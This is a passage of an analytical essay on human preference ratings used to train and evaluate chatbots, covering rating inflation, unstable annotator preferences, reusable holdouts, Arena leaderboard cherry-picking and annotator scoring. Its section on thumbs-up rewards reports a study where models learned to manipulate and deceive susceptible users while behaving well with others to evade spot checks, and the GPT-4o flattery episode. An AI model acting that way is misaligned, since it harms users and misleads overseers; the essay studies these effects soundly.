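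Choices people make when they know they are training an AI are not necessarily the biased ones. Treiman gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from human drivers. People who know they are teaching it might drive more carefully than usual, and the car might then stop at yellow lights in a city where the drivers behind it expect it to go through. Their driving would misrepresent how people usually drive, but it could still show how they think a car should drive. Similarly, a reader who picks a goldfish poem to enjoy is answering a different question from one who picks a poem to teach a chatbot. A developer has to decide which question it wants answered before it can tell whether an old label is suitable.

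### Ratings that decide pay or reputation

Taylor and Wherry proposed in 1951 that managers would rate employees higher when the ratings decided pay or promotion than when they served research or coaching. Roughly half of the later studies found this effect.

*Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 studies that had deliberately varied the purpose of a rating, with a total sample of 57,775. Ratings for administrative purposes such as pay were on average a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research. An employee who would get an average rating in confidential research would score higher than about 63% of those research ratings if the score decided her pay.

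The difference was larger when practising managers rated their real subordinates than in laboratory studies, as one would expect if managers inflate scores because the scores have consequences. Jawahar and Williams list several motives for inflation, including avoiding an unpleasant conversation, protecting someone's pay rise and encouraging a poor performer. Managers also sometimes mark down a rebellious employee who works well.

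Most of these motives arise only when the rater is judging a person. An annotator who gives a chatbot's poem a low score doesn't have to face the chatbot afterward, so the result applies much more to the phone company's scores for its agents than to ordinary preference labels. Annotators do have a different motive to distort their ratings. If a vendor decides who keeps getting work by comparing annotators' choices with an expert's, an annotator has a reason to pick the answer she expects the expert to pick. The records wouldn't show that she was guessing the expert's opinion instead of giving her own.

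Ratings that have consequences can inflate over the years, as they did on one large online labour market where employers rate freelancers from 1 to 5 stars. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that the average rating there rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85%.

Filippas and colleagues estimate that over half of the increase in freelancers' star ratings during a six-year period was inflation rather than improvement by the freelancers. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later reviews. The text did become more positive, but not nearly enough to explain the rise in ratings. Employers who called a job "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

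For ten months, the platform also asked employers for a second, private rating that neither the freelancer nor future employers would see. This was close to an experiment on how a rating's purpose affects it. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% publicly gave the freelancer four or more stars. Over those ten months, private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose.

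Then the platform began to show future employers the private ratings, as averages that hid who had given each score. Private ratings started rising immediately, although the tone of the written reviews barely changed. Employers had little reason to fear revenge, since freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given them a low score. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers raised their ratings because they didn't want to damage someone's prospects. This is the best evidence in the literature that use affects ratings, because the question stayed the same and the main change was in how the answer would be used.

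Inflation also reinforces itself. Once nearly everyone has five stars, a four-star rating seriously harms a worker's reputation, so a considerate employer gives five. A developer who wanted to train on these ratings would need to know the year as well as the score, because the meaning of a score changes over time.

### What compressed scores do to a reward model

If every supervisor added exactly one point to every score, a reward model trained on pairs would learn the same thing, because only the order of the two scores in each pair matters. But scales have a maximum, and generous raters give many scores at or near it.

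Suppose a developer wants to train on the labour market's ratings. It takes two similar jobs at random and treats the one with more stars as the winner. When 33% of jobs get five stars, both jobs in a pair have five stars 0.33² = 11% of the time. At 85% this happens 72% of the time, and those pairs have no winner. Assume that when the scores differ, the better job has the higher score nine times out of ten, and that the developer counts each tie as half a vote for each side. Ignoring ties lower down the scale, the results are:

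| | 33% of jobs get five stars | 85% of jobs get five stars |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied at five stars | 11% | 72% |
| Votes for the better job | 86% | 61% |
| Gap between the reward model's scores | 1.8 | 0.46 |
| Odds of the better kind of work multiply by (β = 0.5) | 35 | 2.5 |

The jobs differ in quality by the same amount in both columns, but the reward model learns a gap only about a quarter as large from the inflated scores.

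The developer could drop the ties instead. That would restore the gap but leave 28 usable pairs in every 100, down from 89, so the developer would need about three times as many ratings. Even with more ratings, nearly all the remaining pairs would compare a five-star job with a visibly flawed one. A model can learn from these pairs to avoid bad work, but they contain very little information about what separates good work from excellent work.

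Pooling ratings given for different purposes causes a further error. Suppose the phone company pools scores from two call centres whose agents are equally good. One centre uses the scores for coaching and the other for bonuses, and the bonus scores are a third of a standard deviation higher, the average difference Jawahar and Williams found. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a random reply from the bonus centre outscores one from the coaching centre about 59% of the time. A reward model that can distinguish the centres by their style would score the bonus centre's replies 0.38 higher than equally good replies from the coaching centre. With β at 0.5, training would roughly double the odds of answering in the bonus centre's style.

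The company can avoid this by never pairing replies from different centres, but only if someone recorded what each score was for. A provenance record that lists the rater, date and instructions but not the consequences of the score would lack this information.

### Labels without a settled preference

In the cases so far, the rater has an opinion, and the purpose of the rating distorts how she reports it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that raters always have an opinion. Their paper, *Position*, argues that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, and draws on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no view and to be answering out of politeness.

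Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings by how much they reveal about the rater. A "non-attitude" reveals nothing, because the rater has no preference and answers only because the task requires it. The rater forms a "constructed preference" on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording can produce a different answer. A "measurement artifact" comes from a faulty task or a rater who misread it. The remaining ratings reflect genuine preferences, which should stay much the same when someone asks the rater again later or in other words.

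Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for people who had rated the same thing twice in PRISM, a 2024 dataset of scores from 0 to 100 (not the 2026 project of the same name). In 44 cases, one person's scores for the same model's identical answer to an identical request differed by at least 15 points, and the average difference was 35 points. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference that hadn't settled.

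The team selected these cases for being inconsistent, so they illustrate inconsistency but can't show how common it is. PRISM's participants also saw up to four answers side by side at the start of a conversation. A rater may reasonably score "Hi there!" differently next to three warmer greetings than next to three error messages. If so, the rater did have a preference, formed by comparing the answers.

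The second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators scored how harmful requests were. Three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. Annotators scored the two requests in a pair within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to do essentially the same thing.

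Annotators in the more consistent half rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on the 100-point scale than those in the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the change in the average from filtering, but the figure is the difference between the two halves. If the halves were equally large, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

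Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases ratings towards leniency about harm, so more data won't average it out. That may be right, but part of the pattern could come from the scale. Someone who scores every alarming request between 90 and 100 can't be 15 points inconsistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. A filter for consistency would then remove people with moderate views along with people who weren't paying attention. The 18.6% shows that the verdicts depend heavily on which raters the developer keeps, but not which set of verdicts is better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

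Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, and that traits such as demographics and ideology barely predicted who would be inconsistent. They use these findings to answer the objection that the annotators were careless and that vendors already know how to remove careless people. Another objection is that a reward model can reasonably learn a wavering preference as a weak one, for example when someone picks poem A in 75% of contexts. They accept this for constructed preferences, but it doesn't work for a rater who has no preference, or for one whose choice follows the order in which the poems appeared.

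They don't think all labels are like this. Raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and the problem is mostly with unfamiliar or value-laden questions. Consistency checks also miss differences in how annotators interpret the criteria. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can be perfectly consistent while their ratings measure different things.

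A preference that raters form while answering a question depends partly on that question, so it may not hold when the rating is reused for another purpose. Experiments since 1971 have found people who choose A over B when asked to pick one but give B the higher number when they score both. A developer who converts old scores into pairs in the usual way, by treating the higher-scored item as the preferred one, assumes that raters would also have chosen it in a direct comparison. Re-rating a small share of the items with the wording or order changed would give some idea of how far a particular set of ratings can be trusted outside its original task, and would cost much less than re-rating them all.

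Raters' working conditions might also affect their ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes an audit to test whether stressed or distressed raters reward different answers. Suppose calm raters are evenly split between two replies to an upset user, and strained raters prefer the more soothing one 65% of the time. If 40% of the labels come from strained raters, the soothing reply wins 56% of the votes, and collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions won't change that. The paper sets out five predictions and a plan for a pilot study but has no results yet. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who label disturbing content, not from people who compare chatbots' answers. Developers rarely publish anything about raters' workload or breaks, so outsiders can't test the idea on real training data.

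### Thumbs as a reward

A user who clicks a thumbs up is usually reacting to one answer, but a developer that trains on the click uses it to shape how the model answers everyone. Researchers showed in simulation that this could produce bad results before it did so in public.

In November 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive, for instance by encouraging a user's harmful habit when the user wanted encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with the rest, so a spot check would probably have missed the manipulation. Adding safety training, or having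 another model filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The users were simulated by language models, so the study did not establish whether real people's ratings would have the same effect.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that its replies had become flattering. It praised poor ideas and, by OpenAI's account, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

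OpenAI explained the cause in a post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. It also added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

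An invented example shows how an extra reward can do this without anyone touching the main one. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward for thumbs gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the thumbs have a weight of w and the main reward has the rest, the honest answer wins only while

$$0.4\,(1-w) > 0.7\,w$$

which holds for w below about 0.36. At a weight of 0.3 the model still has a reason to be honest, and at 0.4 it has a reason to flatter. A modest change in the mixture can therefore reverse the behaviour, and so can several small changes that push the same way. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, or said how much of the problem came from the thumbs and how much from the other changes.

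The checks before release missed the model's flattery. The usual automated tests looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the test and trial results. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor safeguard when the model has learned to please them, because the training reward and the trial can both favour flattery.

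The main reward had this problem too, because annotators' labels can also encourage flattery. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Users' thumbs ratings apparently made the flattery worse.

After the episode, OpenAI said it would test for flattery before releases and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics were good. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers for flattery and used the scores in training, in effect adding a reward to correct for what models had learned from other ratings. On requests designed to provoke flattery, the share of flattering answers fell from 14.5% to under 6%.

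When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, enough users complained that OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Their attachment suggests that many of the thumbs-up ratings had been sincere and that the ratings measured approval fairly well. But using these ratings as a training reward also assumes that an answer people approve of on the spot is good for them, and a click gives no evidence of that.

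## Whether ratings used to evaluate a model can be kept out of its training

Developers sometimes tell raters that their ratings will be used to measure a model but not to train it. Google said nearly this about GlobalLogic's raters. The promise would suit a rater who doesn't want to shape an AI model. It would also help the developer, because a model can't learn to please raters whose ratings aren't used to train it. But a developer measures models to decide what to do next, so a rating can change a model without entering its training data.

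### Training, choosing and reporting

A developer can use a set of ratings to train a model, to choose between versions of a model, or only to report how a finished model did. OpenAI trained on ratings when it rewarded GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings. A developer chooses by ratings if it trains 16 versions on other data, has people rate their answers and releases the version they like best. It uses ratings only for reporting if it would have released the same model whatever the ratings were. This is probably rare, because a developer that changes its next model after a disappointing report is still using the ratings to choose between versions, though more slowly.

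These uses differ in how much information passes from the raters to the developer. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and it takes four of them to pick out one of 16 versions:

$$\log_2 16 = 4$$

So the choice passes on at most 4 bits, whether a hundred people voted or a million. A file of 10,000 labels, each either "A" or "B", can pass on up to 10,000 bits, or fewer if the developer could have guessed some of the labels. For example, if the developer already knew that raters pick the longer answer 70% of the time, each label adds about 0.88 bits on average.

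Four bits can still change a product a great deal. If the winner is the one version in 16 that flatters people, every user gets a flattering chatbot. But 4 bits can carry very little of the ratings' detail into the model. When ten thousand voters pass on 4 bits between them, those bits reveal almost nothing about any one voter, and the model can't have learned the quirks of individual votes. This should reassure a rater who doesn't want a developer to copy her judgements into a model, but not one who wants no influence on the model at all.

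### Why the winner looks better than it is

Choosing also spoils the measurement. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a chatbot against a rival, with 400 votes for each version, and every version is exactly as good as the rival. Each should win half its votes, but chance moves the results by a typical amount, the standard error, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} = 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the middle, so the best version will appear to win about 50 + 1.87 × 2.5 = 54.7% of its votes. If the developer publishes that figure, it reports an advantage that doesn't exist, although all 8,000 votes were honest and nobody trained on any of them.

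Versions usually do differ in quality, and then picking the top scorer finds a real improvement. If the true win rates vary around 50% by 2.5 points, the same amount as the sampling error, the measured rates will vary by about 3.5 points. The winner will then have a measured win rate of 56.6% on average, but a true one of about 53.3%. The test was worth running, though luck accounts for about half of the apparent gain.

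The remedy is to collect new votes on the winner and report only those. That costs money each time, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse ratings.

### What a sealed set can withstand

A holdout is data that a developer keeps out of training to measure a model fairly. Preference labels make a convenient holdout for a reward model. The reward model scores both answers in each pair, and the developer counts how often the higher score matches the rater's choice. Preference labels work less well for testing a chatbot. Knowing that a rater preferred goldfish poem A to poem B doesn't help the developer judge a new poem from a later version, so the developer needs either new votes or a reward model in place of the voters.

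Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how badly a reused holdout can mislead. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label that was effectively a coin flip, so no method could predict it more than half the time. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and tested it on the same holdout. The classifier appeared to be right over 63% of the time, even though the analyst had previously used the holdout only to choose attributes.

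The paper also has a rule that limits this damage. If a developer has learned at most k bits from a holdout, it can have learned at most $2^k$ different things, and so can have ended up with at most $2^k$ different models to test. The chance of a misleading result is then at most $2^k$ times what it would be for a model chosen without looking. Combined with a standard bound for a holdout of n independent ratings, this gives

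$$P(\text{error above } \tau) \le 2^k \times 2e^{-2\tau^2 n}$$

where τ is the error that the developer will tolerate. The table shows how many ratings the bound requires for 95% confidence that a measured accuracy is within 5 points of the truth.

| What the developer has learned from the holdout | Bits | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | about 740 |
| Which of 16 versions did best | 4 | about 1,300 |
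| The same at ten releases | 40 | about 6,300 |
| The same at 50 releases | 200 | about 28,500 |
| All of 10,000 binary labels | 10,000 | about 1.4 million |

Making a few choices based on the holdout weakens the bound only slightly. But a developer that has seen all 10,000 labels would need a holdout 140 times as large as the one it has, so the bound gives it no assurance. These are worst-case figures, and they assume that the ratings are independent. A set in which five annotators supplied half of the labels, as in WebGPT, is effectively smaller than its label count.

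### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' main proposal is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the developer and the sealed data. In the case of a reward model, it would work like this:

1. The developer submits a reward model, and the algorithm measures its accuracy on the training labels and on the sealed labels.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, say 4 points, the algorithm replies with the training figure, which the developer already knew. It adds a little random noise to the threshold, so that the developer can't work out exactly where the sealed figure lies.
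3. If they differ by more, it replies with the sealed figure plus some noise, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

A reward model that scores 76% on the training labels and 74% on the sealed ones is reported as scoring 76%. A model that has overfitted, scoring 85% on the training labels and 73% on the sealed ones, might be reported as scoring 73.4%, and the budget shrinks.

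The method works because an expected answer carries little information. Fifty pass-or-fail answers can carry 50 bits, but if at most five are failures, there are only about 2.4 million possible sequences, or about 21 bits. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every reply stays within the chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out, even if the developer bases each question on all earlier replies. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the developer doesn't overfit too often. The proof assumes that the holdout examples are independent draws from one unchanging population, and that the developer never sees them except through the algorithm.

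When the simulated analyst used Thresholdout on the coin flips, it no longer reported a false success. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes did help predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The formal guarantee requires far more ratings than the experiments used. For 100 questions, a budget of ten, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the paper's formula requires about 55 million sealed ratings. A developer could instead collect a fresh set of about 1,700 ratings for every question, or 166,000 in all. So for human ratings, the proof is mostly evidence that the idea is sound. The algorithm may work with far fewer ratings in practice, as it did in the experiments with 10,000 examples, but the theorem would not then guarantee the result.

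### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) solves a narrower problem with a simpler rule. In a machine-learning competition, teams submit predictions, and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score on hidden labels. Teams can submit many times, so they can gradually fit their predictions to those labels.

Exact scores make this easy. A cheat can submit sets of random guesses, keep those that score above half, and combine them by majority vote. Each set kept matches those particular labels slightly better than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 submissions, a rough calculation puts the combined guess at 61% on the leaderboard, though it would get 50% on any other data.

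Under the Ladder, the organiser scores each submission privately and compares it with the team's previous best. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the leaderboard shows the old best again, and the team learns only that it hasn't improved enough. With a margin of 5 points, a team's best score can rise only about 20 times between 0 and 100%, however often it submits. At that margin, by Blum and Hardt's count, the results of 100 submissions contain at most about 285 bits of information, whereas 100 exact scores on 5,000 labels could reveal around 1,230 bits.

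For k submissions and n hidden labels, the error in the best score is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

whereas with exact scores it can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. The number of submissions therefore hardly matters under the Ladder. Organisers may not know what margin to set, so there is also a version that sets it from the data, by testing whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce.

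The Ladder's guarantee is weaker than Thresholdout's because it covers only the best score, not the score of every submission. It also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden labels required for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a team with 27 accounts would require 27 times as many. Blum and Hardt describe a stricter variant that avoids this assumption by using one ladder for each rank instead of each team.

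The threat may be smaller in practice than in theory. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard, which showed little overfitting. They suggest that people who only check whether their latest attempt clearly beats the last one are in effect already following the Ladder.

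### Three uses of Arena's votes

The best-known human ratings for comparing models are the votes on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two models and see their names only after voting. Arena turns the votes into Bradley-Terry scores, scaled so that a model with a 400-point lead wins ten times for every loss. The lucky 54.7% winner above would gain about 33 points.

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), and said the world needs a neutral third party to test AI.

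Arena has never used its votes only to report how models perform. In its March 2024 policy, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, said it would periodically publish 20% of the votes with the requests and answers, and offered early access to developers who wanted to improve their models. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, lets developers test several unreleased versions under anonymous labels. Arena gives them the results privately and shares conversation data "to help them improve their models", after using software to remove personal information.

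The policy doesn't mention votes in that sentence. But the paid service that LMArena (now Arena) introduced in September 2025 includes representative samples of the feedback itself. Sacra's *Arena Public Evaluation Infrastructure* reports that Arena also trained its own router, Max (software that decides which model should handle a request), on more than 5 million votes.

One vote can therefore count towards a public ranking, help a developer choose between code-named versions, and end up as training data. Arena is fairly open about this. Its *FAQ* says that it shares conversations with companies working to improve AI, and that visitors' feedback can influence "which models move forward". Arena isn't breaking a promise to visitors who read the FAQ, but people who come to try out chatbots for free may not read it.

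### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how this sharing affects the ranking. They combined several sources covering 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also crawled the site for about 5,800 further comparisons to find models under test. They disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena. They began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

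*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a few large companies were testing many versions privately and publishing only one. Meta tested 27 on the main site shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google tested ten, and academic laboratories tested none.

The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much a second try could raise a score. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

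Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap. If the published margins of about 20 points are the usual 95% ranges, two copies of one model will typically differ by about 12 points, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. But this doesn't rebut the criticism, because a developer that publishes the better of two scores gains from this noise.

The gain from testing more versions is harder to determine. Singh and colleagues simulated it but give inconsistent figures, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena objects that any such figure depends on how much spread the simulation assumes. It estimates a gain of about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If that means 3,000 votes for each version, the calculation used earlier for 20 equally good versions gives about 14 points for 50, so Arena's estimate is reasonable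 for equally good versions. The gain would be larger with fewer votes.

Arena also says that the bias fades as new votes arrive, and it now marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. The new votes help a lot. If the lucky version won 54.7% of 400 votes before release and then wins half of 2,000 new ones, its overall share falls to 50.8%, and its unearned lead falls from 33 points to about 5. Leaving out the pre-release votes would remove that lead entirely.

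In an early reply on social media, Arena said it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The blogger Simon Willison answered that this misses the point about cherry-picking. He seems to be right, because the developer can see the scores before choosing which model to release. Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every test score and limit each developer to, for example, three versions at a time, but Arena's current policy includes neither measure.

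### The gain from training on Arena's data

Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that runs its own model receives every request Arena sends to that model. Cohere's share of the requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one version to three. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data on the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

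To measure how much such data helps, they trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters. Each copy had the same amount of training, but 0%, 30% or 70% of its examples came from Arena. They then compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

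| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge didn't improve. Singh and colleagues conclude that training on Arena's data teaches a model to do well on Arena in particular.

Arena fairly objects that the 112% doesn't apply to the live site, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's human rankings, but the correlation could be weaker for models trained on this kind of request. They could have settled this by entering all three copies on Arena. MMLU is also a narrow check, because a model could become much more pleasant to talk to without knowing any more facts. The experiment used training material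 from Arena's comparisons but didn't separate the effect of the votes from that of the requests and answers, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed.

Still, some transfer to the live site is likely, because visitors often send the same requests. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 requests that Arena had sent to Cohere's models and found that, in an average month, a fifth were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January, so a developer with the December data had already seen some of the requests used to test models in January.

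New votes correct a score that was high by luck, but a model that has learned what Arena's visitors like will keep its high score, because it will please the next 2,000 voters too. Whether that counts as cheating depends on how closely those visitors resemble the people who will use the model. One set of 33,000 Arena conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The reusable holdout and the Ladder have the same limitation, because they guarantee accuracy only for the population that supplied the sealed ratings.

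Arena sees developers' access to its data as a benefit because it helps them build what millions of people prefer. Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena*, proposes releasing all the data to everyone. That would be fairer to small developers and would make clear that the leaderboard rewards training for the leaderboard. It would also end any separation between measuring and training, and publish the requests of people who may not have expected them to be seen so widely.

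### How much separation is possible

Strict separation is possible if someone other than the developer holds the ratings in a sealed set and the developer consults it only a few times. About 1,300 ratings are enough for one choice among 16 versions, and about 7,700 for 50 pass-or-fail answers, according to the bound used in the table. A developer could afford to collect either number. The holder would have to log every answer, because the bound depends on the total number given. It would also have to replace the set now and then, even before it was used up. The English share of requests on Arena fell from over 80% to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025, so a set sealed at the start of that period would no longer have represented Arena's requests by the end.

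The requests used in an evaluation are harder to keep from the developer than the ratings. A chatbot has to receive a request to answer it, so if the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer receives the request too. Keeping requests secret would mean running the model on someone else's computers, which companies that guard their models closely may refuse to allow.

A developer that consults the same set of ratings at every release can keep them only partly separate from training. The information it gains from each use adds up, and its staff also learn from the results in ways that aren't logged. Singh and colleagues note that a developer can benefit from Arena's data without training on it, for instance by adjusting the mix of its other training data to match. If visitors keep preferring cheerful answers, someone will eventually collect more cheerful examples. The developer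 can truthfully promise raters that it won't train on their ratings, but not that the ratings won't affect the model.

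## Whether a firm can keep work evaluation and AI training apart

A company that collects ratings at work can promise not to judge its workers by data it collected to train a model. It can also promise not to train a model on data it collected to judge them. Data vendors can hardly make the first promise, because they check annotators' work by looking at the same labels they sell. Ordinary employers have more choice. In April 2026, Meta publicly promised its staff that it would not use AI training data in their performance reviews.

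### One label with two uses

A single label can be both a training example and an entry in the annotator's performance record. Suppose the annotator in Lyon compares the goldfish poems again and this time picks B. The vendor sends her label to a developer, who uses it to train a reward model to score B higher and A lower. The vendor's software also records a disagreement in her performance record, because a senior annotator had already picked A.

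Vendors produce such records in a few standard ways. Some mix in hidden test questions, which are pairs that look like any other task but for which the vendor has already settled on an answer. Others calculate an agreement score, which is how often an annotator's labels match those of an expert or of other annotators. Annotators with poor results can lose a project or an account. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Facebook's contract moderators could lose their jobs over a few errors in a week, and compares their conditions to those of data labellers and model raters today.

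Liu and colleagues, whose case for testing annotators against themselves came up earlier, also work out how a vendor should pay people on the basis of such tests. In their model, an annotator judges a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The chance that one of her labels passes a check is

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

where c measures how informative the check is. If two careful judgements always match, c is 1, and if they match no more often than coin flips, it is 0. For an expert check on the goldfish poems, where careful people matched 58% of the time in the earlier example, c is only 0.16. If the vendor instead shows her the same pair twice, and careful people repeat their choice 95% of the time, c is 0.9.

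Real data is no easier to check than that example. For three of the four public datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator. A vendor that could pay experts to check that many labels every week could pay them to do the annotation instead.

Even a good check is a crude basis for pay. Suppose a vendor shows each annotator 100 pairs twice and pays a bonus to everyone who gives the same answer on at least 90. With c at 0.9, an annotator who is careful 95% of the time will repeat her answer on about 93 pairs on average, and one who is careful 80% of the time will do so on about 86. By chance, the first annotator will miss the bonus 11% of the time, and the second will earn it 16% of the time.

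Liu and colleagues prove that paying annotators in proportion to their number of matches is better for the developer than paying a single bonus. They measure the shortfall between what the developer gets under each scheme and what it would get if it could observe care directly. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks like 1/n under proportional pay, but only like $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ with a single bonus. Four times as many checks cut the shortfall to about a quarter in the first case and to a little under half in the second. The theorem assumes an idealised annotator who dislikes risk and chooses only how much care to take, whereas real annotators can also choose what to say.

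### How agreement scores change the labels

When annotators are scored on agreement with an expert, those with minority preferences gain the most by guessing the expert's answer instead of giving their own. Suppose again that 70% of people prefer poem A and the expert's choice is like a random draw from the public, and that an annotator can tell which poem is more popular. If she prefers B, she will match the expert 30% of the time by saying so and 70% of the time by picking A instead. Annotators who prefer A lose nothing by being honest, so the only people with a reason to misreport are those whose labels would have shown that some readers disagree.

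If everyone gives in to that pressure, agreement with the expert rises from 58% to 70%, and the vendor can report that quality has improved. But the share of labels for A also rises, from 70% to 100%. Even if only half of those who prefer B switch, A gets 85% of the labels. With the penalty weight β at 0.5, training then multiplies the odds of A against B by about 32, compared with about 5 if everyone had answered honestly.

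Scoring this way is fine for arithmetic or house style, where the developer wants the expert's answer, but it does harm when applied to matters of taste.

Comparing annotators' ratings with their own earlier ones removes the reason to guess what an expert thinks, but an annotator who always picks the longer answer will agree with herself every time without reading either answer. Swapping the order of the two answers wouldn't catch her, though it would catch someone who always clicks on the left.

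A vendor could also use different pairs for evaluation and training, scoring annotators only on the test questions and selling only the other labels. This would keep annotators' ordinary labels out of their performance records. It wouldn't necessarily make those labels more honest, because annotators can't tell which pairs are tests and so have a reason to treat every pair as one. The vendor would have to tell them which kinds of pair it never scores, for instance that it tests people on questions with a correct answer and never on which poem they like. That would make the tests slightly easier to spot, but it seems worthwhile to get labels that reflect what annotators think.

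### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026 Meta started installing software on its US employees' computers that records mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Meta wanted the data to train AI agents to do office work, since models still had trouble with dropdown menus, keyboard shortcuts and similar tasks. The software runs on a designated list of work apps and websites, including Gmail (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*).

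Meta's Model Capability Initiative (MCI) mostly records things other than ratings, although it could capture a rating whenever an employee approves a colleague's code or types an appraisal. It is a useful case because Meta made an unusually public promise to keep training data apart from work evaluation.

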